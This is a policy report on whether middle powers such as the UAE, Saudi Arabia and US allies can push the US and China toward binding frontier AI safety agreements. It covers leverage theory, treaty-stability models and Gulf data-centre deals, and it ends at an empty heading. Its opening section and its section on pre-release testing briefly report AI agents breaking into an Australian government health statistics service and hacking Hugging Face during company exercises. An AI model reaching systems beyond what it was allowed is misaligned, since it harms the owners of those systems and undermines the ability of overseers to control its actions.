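# Middle powers as swing actors in international agreements on frontier AI safety

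## Middle powers and the search for a frontier AI safety agreement

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, carry out research and work through long tasks on their own. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, but the models can cause harm in other countries too. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records of individual patients. No binding international rule governed how OpenAI tested the model.

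Governments have talked since 2023 about preventing such harm together. A frontier safety agreement is an agreement between states to limit, test or monitor frontier AI in order to prevent large-scale harm. It is binding if it creates obligations under international law, so that a government that breaks it violates a legal duty to the other parties. Declarations and voluntary commitments create no such duty, however firm their wording. A binding treaty may still lack inspectors and penalties, and governments sometimes keep voluntary promises.

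### Which countries count as middle powers

A middle power is a state, or the European Union acting as one, that cannot match the US or China in frontier AI but has enough economic or diplomatic weight to affect what they do. A swing actor is a country whose choice to join, stay out or change sides could alter whether an agreement forms or holds. A middle power may not be a swing actor in a particular negotiation if everyone already knows which way it will go.

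There is no agreed list of middle powers. One common version, in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, names Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with blocs like the EU. The document is a call for proposals from a funder that expects to spend around $10 million on the subject, and it treats the list as open. Astralis says it believes AI is more likely to turn out safe if "a wider range of democratic countries" shapes it, which partly explains its choice of countries. These countries also have things that AI developers need or want: parts of the chip and robotics supply chains, capital, large markets, skilled people and competent civil services.

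The foundation's list omits India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, though each has a claim to be included. India has a vast number of users and engineers, Brazil has a large market and a voice in the developing world, and the two Gulf states have money, land and energy for data centres. Leaving them out also removes most of the countries that have a real choice of side, since all four keep working ties with both Washington and Beijing. Most of the states the foundation does name are military allies of the United States. They bargain with Washington, but few people would believe a threat from them to side with Beijing.

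The shorter list is still defensible, because it includes most of the governments with a record of acting on frontier safety. The foundation's examples are the EU's AI Act, Britain's AI Safety Institute, which other countries copied, and a research agenda that Singapore brokered among scientists from the US, China and elsewhere. A country can have a lot of influence and use it on chips or tariffs instead of safety. Only the individual cases can show whether the wider group has ever asked for safety.

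### What an agreement might contain

Most proposals draw on four kinds of measure, which differ a good deal in how much they ask of a government.

Testing before release is the most familiar measure an agreement could require. A public institute or an independent firm gives a new model tasks that would expose dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in real software or coaching a novice through making a pathogen. An agreement would have to name the abilities to test, the people who run the tests and the result that blocks a release. Checks at release also come late. An OpenAI model entered the Australian system during the company's own exercise, as did the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered either incident.

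Incident reporting requires less of governments. Each agrees to tell the others about serious events, such as the theft of a model or an AI agent loose in a foreign network. For this to work, they need a shared idea of what counts as serious, a named contact in each government, and some understanding of what a government will do when it receives a report.

Limits are the most demanding measure. A limit on capability would bar models beyond a certain level of skill, which requires a test that developers cannot easily game. A limit on compute is simpler to write down. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI and the data centres that house them, but engineers also use the word for the amount of calculation that goes into a model. That amount is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. A hundred thousand chips, each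 doing 10^15 useful operations a second for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds), perform roughly 8.6 × 10^26 operations. This is about 86 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. A compute limit is attractive because regulators can estimate the figure before training starts, but better methods extract more ability from the same compute, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive every year.

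Neither sort of limit means much without verification, the checks by which parties to an agreement confirm that the others are keeping it. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it draws so much electricity. It is harder to check what the chips are computing. Inspectors would need to learn whether a company was training a forbidden model without learning the company's secrets, and each side would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Third countries might be useful here. Astralis Foundation suggests them as neutral parties for verification and as independent evaluators, and some of them make parts of the chips that inspectors would be counting.

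### How far chips and models sit in two countries

Any such agreement depends on the US and China because so much of what it would govern is theirs. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that, as of March 2025, the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else. The exact shares are uncertain because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total and builders have added a great deal since. The estimates also count machines by location. American companies own or rent many of the machines in other countries, so the American share by control is probably higher.

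The same pattern holds for AI models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from Europe. In September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) still described the two countries as the makers of the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind. Its examples were Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

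The United States has more compute than China, and its government works to keep that lead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Because those data centres are in third countries, the governments of those countries are involved in the contest whether they want to be or not.

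### The position in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits frontier AI. The closest is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Its obligations concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit what developers may build or require models to pass a test before release.

A series of summits produced voluntary texts instead. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul, in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The companies came from the US and China but also from France, Canada, South Korea and the Emirates. In Paris, in February 2025, around sixty countries signed a statement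 on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained much less about catastrophic harm, and the United States and Britain declined to sign. Of these three summits, only Bletchley produced a text that both the American and Chinese governments signed. A fourth summit followed in New Delhi in 2026.

By September 2026 the American position had hardened. On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly opened, 22 countries led by Norway and Finland adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. This account comes from *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI and so had reason to highlight a refusal. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council.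 They asked for international cooperation, better disclosure of incidents, and common standards for testing models, which would apply most directly to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Trump's objection did not extend to talks with China alone. CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) traced such talks to a 2023 summit in San Francisco, which led to a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two countries' leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and President Xi Jinping took up the idea of a dialogue again in Beijing in May 2026. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had just held a "first dialogue" on AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" must mean the first within those negotiations, since officials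 had already met in Geneva.

Xi's state visit to Washington that week ended with an agreement on a standing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the two. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China wrote "in November 2026". Neither text set any limits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though some analysts valued the working-level contacts it produced.

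The incident channel is the more concrete of the two results, but it is still mostly an outline. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises, with the advantage that the two sides need not trust each other first. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV that, as he understood it, the channel was already running. But in mid-November EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes cited, worried that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Older hotlines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy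 in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

Expectations for the November dialogue were higher. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would have brought the first of the four measures into the talks, though only as an exchange of information. EconoTimes reported that China's public summary had not listed testing as a topic. By 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for the session.

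Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and counted this among the main achievements of the trip. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but their report contains no agreement on military AI and no session of the dialogue. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that both leaders favoured some minimum safeguards but had not defined them. The same day, he spoke against strong regulation. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that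 neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. The leaders' talks may have been the promised exchange, since the White House had said only "by November", but they produced no published commitment on testing. Either way, Abiri is right that the incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Abiri argued that an idea that had become American policy stood in the way.

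China is an obstacle too. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but, as Lim and Kok noted, objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. It would see a ceiling on compute as a way to freeze the American lead, which officials in Washington describe as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both governments are also forming groups with other countries. The United States coordinates the security of AI and chip supply chains through a group called Pax Silica, and China has started a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reported that when a journalist asked in November about an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive circles.

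The leaders' next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where several of the countries they are courting will also have seats. Those countries cannot write a frontier safety agreement without the two states that hold most of the chips and the best models, but they control things that both states want and could ask for safety commitments in return. Can countries outside this pair move it towards binding rules, and does taking a side first help or hurt?

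## How a third country can raise or lower the odds of an agreement

A country outside the leading pair can influence a bargain between them if it controls something that one of them would not want to lose. Its threats are usually economic, such as closing its market, withholding equipment or giving a data centre site to someone else. The value of such a threat depends less on the initial harm than on how each side could respond.

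### Leverage

Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Power and interdependence*, a standard text on how economic ties create political power, distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a change abroad harms a country before it alters its policies, and vulnerability is how much the change still harms it afterward. Between 1972 and 1975, Soviet purchases drove American grain prices up sharply. The United States was still in the stronger position, because it could store its grain or send it abroad as aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat if it stopped buying American grain.

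Leverage, on this view, is the difference between two losses:

leverage = the other side's loss after it has found substitutes − one's own loss

Suppose a government bars an American AI company from its market. The company loses 5 units of profit at first, but the loss falls to 2 once it wins customers elsewhere. The government's leverage is the company's eventual loss minus the loss to local users. If users can switch to a decent rival and lose only 1, the leverage is 1. If they have no good rival and lose 4, the leverage is −2, and the company can simply wait. A party's outside option is what it can still get if a bargain fails, and a better one reduces its loss.

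A government can attach conditions to market access, its permission for foreign AI companies to sell in the country. Losing those customers hurts a developer with spare computing power much more than one that is short of chips and can sell the same capacity elsewhere. The country's own loss from shutting a company out depends on how good the next-best model is. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, therefore reduce what a country loses by refusing American terms.

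Talent gives a government less bargaining power. Companies hire engineers individually, few governments can order them to return, and a ban on working for foreign firms would first reduce the engineers' own incomes.

A country that hosts data centres has leverage over the companies that build them, but that leverage changes over time. Before construction, a company can choose another host. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site at twelve, so a developer turned away by one country loses only months if it can find power elsewhere. Once the chips are installed, the host can regulate the data centre, tax it or cut its electricity. But chips age, and the host will need an export licence from the American government, which controls their shipment,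 to get the next batch.

Supply inputs can give the most leverage of the four if buyers cannot get them elsewhere. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) distinguishes three sources of economic power: a large market, a partner's dependence on a good it cannot easily replace, and legal authority over a hub through which a network runs. A state with such authority can watch what passes through the hub or cut others off, but only if its own laws and agencies can make the hub's operator obey. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed. On the internet, American agencies could collect information but had no institutions for cutting other states out.

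The Dutch company ASML may be the closest thing a middle power has to such a hub. It has long been the only commercial seller of the machines that print the finest chip circuits. But its machines contain American components, so the Dutch government cannot freely use them as leverage against Washington. A country that hosts data centres has a more limited power to monitor, since it could require operators to report large training runs on its soil.

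Great powers also have leverage over third countries. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes great powers that attach conditions to AI exports and offer exclusive access in return for resources or manufacturing capacity. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, grants that policy made where companies develop AI has outsized leverage over everyone else, but argues that middle powers still matter a great deal for how AI changes people's lives. This is a weaker claim than saying that middle powers can influence what the developers build.

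Countries can gain leverage by acting together. A company shut out of one large market can sell in others, but it has few places left to sell if ten shut it out at once. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends partnerships between countries whose strengths complement each other. Chatham House, however, has described middle powers that do not seek such alliances.

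Even a country with considerable leverage may win no safety concessions. Keohane and Nye warn that countries often fail to turn much of their potential power into bargaining outcomes, partly because the weaker side may care more and endure more. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, uses bargaining theory to show that a less dependent country does not automatically gain political influence. Both sides must prefer trading economic benefits for political concessions to bargaining over the economic benefits alone. For example, a host country might ask Washington for more chips or for independent tests of American models. It will choose the tests only if it values them more than the chips, so a government that mainly wants growth will choose the chips. Washington, in turn, will agree to the tests only if it would rather accept them than supply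 the chips.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Leverage matters to a safety agreement because no world government can make states sign one or keep to it. Without such a government, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that environmental treaties, which face the same problem, achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the simplest version of the mathematics.

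In a simple model with several identical states, a state that restrains itself loses c but gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. If k states join a treaty and restrain themselves, each member receives kb − c and each outsider receives kb. Because b is smaller than c, no state restrains itself alone, even though all of them would be better off if everyone did.

In an example with ten states, each state that joins a treaty gives up 1 unit (c = 1) and provides a benefit of 0.3 units to every state, including itself (b = 0.3). Three members would each lose 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so a treaty of three is not worth having. Four members would each gain 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. If one of the four left, the other three would give up the treaty too and the leaver would get nothing, so it stays. A fifth member would get 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 by staying but 1.2 by leaving, because the other four would carry on without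 it. The treaty therefore settles at four members, who get 0.2 each, while the six outsiders get 1.2 each. The ten states together gain 8, compared with 20 under full cooperation.

In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c divided by b. Barrett emphasises that treaties of this kind therefore attract the fewest members when the world has most to gain from them. If b rises to 0.6, for example, restraint is worth twice as much to everyone, but the stable treaty shrinks from four members to two, and the states gain 10 out of a possible 50.

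A penalty on outsiders can change the result. A state that stays outside a treaty of four or more avoids the cost of restraint, c = 1, and gives up only the benefit that its own restraint would have brought it, b = 0.3, so it gains c − b = 0.7. Any penalty above 0.7 removes that gain. The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer work roughly this way. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members have to be willing to hurt themselves a little to hurt the outsider, so the leverage formula also applies to the penalty.

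Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, add that linking trade to a shared good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose that, among the same ten states, each treaty member can inflict a loss of 0.1 on an outsider, ignoring the cost to the member. Four members can inflict 0.4, which is too little, and the treaty stays at four. Eight members can inflict 0.8, and the last two states join. A country that takes the membership from seven to eight is a swing actor in the strict sense, because the last two states join only if it does.

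### Where AI departs from the model

Barrett said that real countries are not identical, and the assumption that they are is far from true in AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer and so cannot regulate a model at its creation. If New Zealand promised never to train a frontier model, the rest of the world would gain almost nothing, because New Zealand was not going to train one anyway.

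A second invented example, with two leaders, shows what a third country can still do. Each leader's restraint costs that leader 4 and brings both leaders a benefit of 3 each. If both restrain themselves, each gets 6 − 4 = 2. If only one does, the other gets 3. A treaty can still hold, because if one leader breaks it, the other will abandon it too and both will get 0. In Barrett's model, two parties can always sustain a treaty if each can see what the other is doing.

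Suppose a third country builds no models itself but hosts data centres where companies from both sides train the models that the treaty forbids at home. Restraint then prevents less harm, so its benefit to each leader falls from 3 to 1.5. Together the leaders would get 3 − 4 = −1, and neither has a reason to sign. In this example, the deal fails whenever the benefit to each leader is below 2.

Third countries can also raise the odds of an agreement. If a leader loses 4 by restraining itself and gains 3 from its own restraint, it is better off by 1 when it refuses. Third countries can reverse this if together they impose a loss of more than 1 on a leader that refuses, by closing their markets or withholding inputs. Restraint is then the leader's better choice whatever its rival does. For a real superpower these figures could be enormous, and nobody has measured them.

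Finke considers a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. A state outside the treaty then acquires enough chips to train at the cap and begins to build a data centre. Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they have time to stay ahead of that state. The general law of treaties might also excuse them, since it sometimes lets a party invoke a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members would be a likely example. Such a state is less of a danger if members control the supply of chips or can monitor where large clusters appear.

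A third country can also change how much a state stands to lose by holding back in a race, which depends on how far a rival could get ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines agreements enforced partly through the chips themselves, therefore compares agreements by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the race. A country that lends a defector spare computing power increases that advantage, and one that refuses reduces it.

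Three kinds of third country can directly affect the odds of an agreement: those that host compute, those that supply inputs, and those that can close a market that matters to a developer. Diplomatic support counts for less, though it may help persuade other countries to use their leverage.

### Test 1: fewer parties

Siding with a bloc means tying a country's AI supply, rules or diplomacy to the US or to China. Hedging means keeping ties with both to avoid depending on either. Siding with a bloc could change the odds of a binding agreement in at least five ways, some raising them and others lowering them. A case counts as evidence of these effects only if the change resulted from the choice of side and not from an outside shock. The two could be hard to separate, since Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible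 only in a crisis.

Blocs might help by leaving fewer parties to bargain. Suppose the ten states of the first example formed two blocs of five, each acting for the good of all its members. A state would still give up 1 by restraining itself, but its restraint would bring its bloc 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so both blocs would restrain themselves without a treaty. This works only if each bloc's leader counts its members' gains as its own. A self-interested leader may use its authority to stop members from asking for limits.

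If this effect were at work, Washington or Beijing would negotiate safety terms, and its partners would adopt them without reopening negotiations. A sign of the opposite effect would be a government that called for limits before joining a bloc and stopped afterwards, or that voted with the bloc's leader against a text it had earlier supported.

### Test 2: safety conditions

A bloc's leader can demand safety measures as a condition of entry. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses a "club approach" that would give access to the best chips only to countries that follow a common scheme for overseeing compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It argues that states would join because they fear unsafe training runs elsewhere, do not want competitors to undercut their own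 rules, and want to keep buying chips. It also expects that large importers without effective rules on frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent limits on their access.

The evidence would be whether licences, membership texts and contracts require a country to test models, report incidents or limit training runs. Many conditions on chips are instead meant to keep the hardware and the models away from a rival. Guards and locks at a data centre have some safety value because they can prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but they don't stop its owner from building one. A condition would count most if it bound the companies of the bloc's leader as well as the newcomer.

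### Test 3: havens

Countries that stay outside a bloc's rules may attract developers who want to avoid those rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a country acting alone, even the United States, could push high-risk projects and malicious users towards places with less scrutiny. Cloud customers can rent chips remotely, which makes the move easier.

Companies have an interest in playing up the danger that developers will move to the countries with the lightest rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses OpenAI's warnings about this "regulatory arbitrage" when it examines an assumption about how much regulation slows companies down. It adds that the "regulatory clarity" investors are said to seek is often a euphemism for minimal oversight.

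If a developer moved a training run or a risky test to a country that lacked a rule soon after the rule took effect at home, that would be strong evidence that the country was serving as a haven. A new data centre is weak evidence by itself, because cheap power, land and state money could also explain it. A haven can also be inside a bloc. If the bloc's leader has the weakest rules of any member, a country that joins may be aligning itself more closely with the haven.

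### Test 4: a sharper race

If each side recruits partners to win, every new partner may push the other side to go faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the mere possibility of taking over the world by being first to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) risks an intense arms race. Each state would arm for its own safety and frighten the other into doing the same.

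Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when two rivals would hold back without being prompted. The rivals in their model are companies, though they think the results might also apply to the US and China. Each rival chooses a speed of development between zero and one, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, that is slower than the rivals' maximum. When the stronger rival's models get ahead of safety knowledge, both rivals face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. Each rival's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with the other's at a lower rate β.

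Two tied rivals do better by advancing together at the pace of safety than by racing forever if the effective hazard, a measure of the yearly risk from racing, is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety as a share of the maximum speed, and α − β is the yearly growth in profits from a joint race, so the threshold is the growth they give up by going slower. If safety moves at half the maximum speed and a joint race would raise profits by 20 per cent a year, the threshold is 10 per cent a year. Even above this threshold, one rival may be tempted to cheat. In the full analysis, the rivals always race when the hazard is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, and which one does depends heavily on the rivals' expectations.

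A bloc could make racing more likely by guaranteeing customers for stronger models, which would raise the reward for advancing and therefore the level of danger needed to make restraint worthwhile. Secrecy would also make racing more likely, because Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can hide new capabilities for longer. Faster progress on safety favours restraint, so middle powers with good researchers could help, but in their model even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

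If a third country's partnership with the United States or China makes an agreement less likely, officials in the rival capital would probably cite the partnership as a reason to speed up, spend more, disclose less or reject limits. Spending that was already rising before the partnership began would be weak evidence of this effect.

### Test 5: split or linked forums

Two blocs may end up holding separate meetings, each with its own definitions and safety tests. Governments could then sign whichever text required less of them. But a country that takes part in both could carry proposals between them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) builds a theory of this role from South Korea, Singapore and India, which it calls "technological swing states". It identifies three strategies: delaying and hedging, siding with a great power only on selected issues, and mediating between rival sets of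 rules.

Developers cannot fully explain their own AI models, and neither great power can reliably check the other's abilities or promises. The argument is that this gives influence to institutions that can audit and certify, and that a capable country trusted by both sides could host them. Such a country could serve as the neutral verifier that Astralis Foundation has suggested.

A split would show up as competing texts with different signatories and incompatible tests. Linking would leave firmer evidence, such as the same wording in documents from both groups, or a third country's test results that both Washington and Beijing accepted. Membership of both groups is not enough to show linking, because Tran's first strategy includes putting off commitments to keep options open, and a hedging country may join every forum without accepting any obligations.

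## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: hosting data centres in return for chips

Until late 2023 the United Arab Emirates hedged between the United States and China. Its main AI company, G42, bought American chips but also used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology firms. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's choice of suppliers was close to foreign policy. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department began to require an export licence for advanced chips bound for the Gulf states, which forced G42 to choose between the two countries, and it chose the United States. Saudi Arabia later struck a similar bargain on weaker terms.

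### What each side has to offer

AI developers need sites with a great deal of electricity. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have promoted themselves as reliable sources of land and abundant power, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Both also have state money to invest. Gulf governments also promise to build quickly, because the same few people often control the land, the utilities and the capital, but their record so far is ordinary. The first two buildings of the UAE's flagship campus were completed nineteen months after it was unveiled, although a war hit the country in that time. The fastest frontier data centre that Finke describes was built in about four months.

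In return for hosting data centres, the Gulf states want American chips and the industry that chips make possible. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The Emirati government also wants AI for its own use. Larry Ellison, chairman of the American software company Oracle, has said that the first gigawatt of the campus could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

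On AI alone, the Gulf states have less bargaining power than the United States. American developers can build data centres elsewhere, but the Gulf states cannot get chips of the same quality from other suppliers. They have more leverage outside AI. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department loosened export controls on the UAE in July 2026, its stated reasons included decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's "key role" in advancing American interests during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The department also cited the UAE's position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. A middle power far from Iran and without a sovereign wealth fund could not easily offer the same.

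### The bargain step by step

G42 said in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud and to remove Huawei equipment. The two companies also gave the US and Emirati governments binding assurances that they would develop AI securely and responsibly.

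The United States was meanwhile writing general rules for foreign data centres. *Export License Exception Expanded* describes an October 2024 scheme that let data centres meeting strict physical and cyber security requirements receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a much broader rule that set quotas for most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts each country's quota at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. A country could double its quota by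 making certain commitments to the US government.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the quotas. The same week, Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States and placed it within a new "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". Press reports at the time described a supply of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies in the Emirates. Each year's supply would have been up to ten times Biden's basic quota.

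According to Reuters, the UAE agreed in exchange to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The first phase in Abu Dhabi, a $30 billion cluster, is called Stargate UAE.

The chips came more slowly than the announcements. The Commerce Department did not authorise direct purchases of American chips by G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, until November 2025. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements.

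In July 2026, the US Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies import advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 qualified, as did American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI. Ata noted in *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE was the first Arab country to gain this trusted export status, called A:5. Saudi Arabia did not have it and still needed licences.

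The change also raised a question about whose interests it served. The rule promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state investment firm, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company with ties to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify about it and about possible risks to national security. Whatever the motives, the investment is another Emirati asset unrelated to how anyone develops AI.

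### What was running in December 2026

Very little of the 5 gigawatts exists. On 8 December 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that two buildings intended for the first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the plan, were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was only entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment. The UAE already had other AI chips in use. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the country under American licences.

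Saudi Arabia was at an earlier stage than the UAE. Its AI company, Humain, was launched only in May 2025. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists partners including Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, AMD, Microsoft and xAI, and Al-Eqtisadiah puts Humain's planned capacity at more than 6 gigawatts. The systems running by the end of August used chips from the American company AMD and, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, were serving customers inside and outside the kingdom.

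In October, Humain announced plans for up to 84 more megawatts of AI computing capacity with Nvidia. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 megawatts of this were for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the capacity at the equivalent of about 27,000 GPUs, with the first chips due in the last quarter of 2026 and later models in 2027.

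Those figures imply about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. As a rough estimate, at that ratio the 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would power 64,000 GPUs and the full 5 gigawatts about 1.6 million. The 35,000 chips that the US government authorised for G42 in 2025 would fill a little over half of the first two buildings.

Saudi money is going into power connections before chips. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million in two parts. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the smaller part pays for GPUs drawing about 25 megawatts and the larger for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. Hancock (2026) warned in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that Humain could also struggle to secure customers.

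### Who controls a data centre abroad

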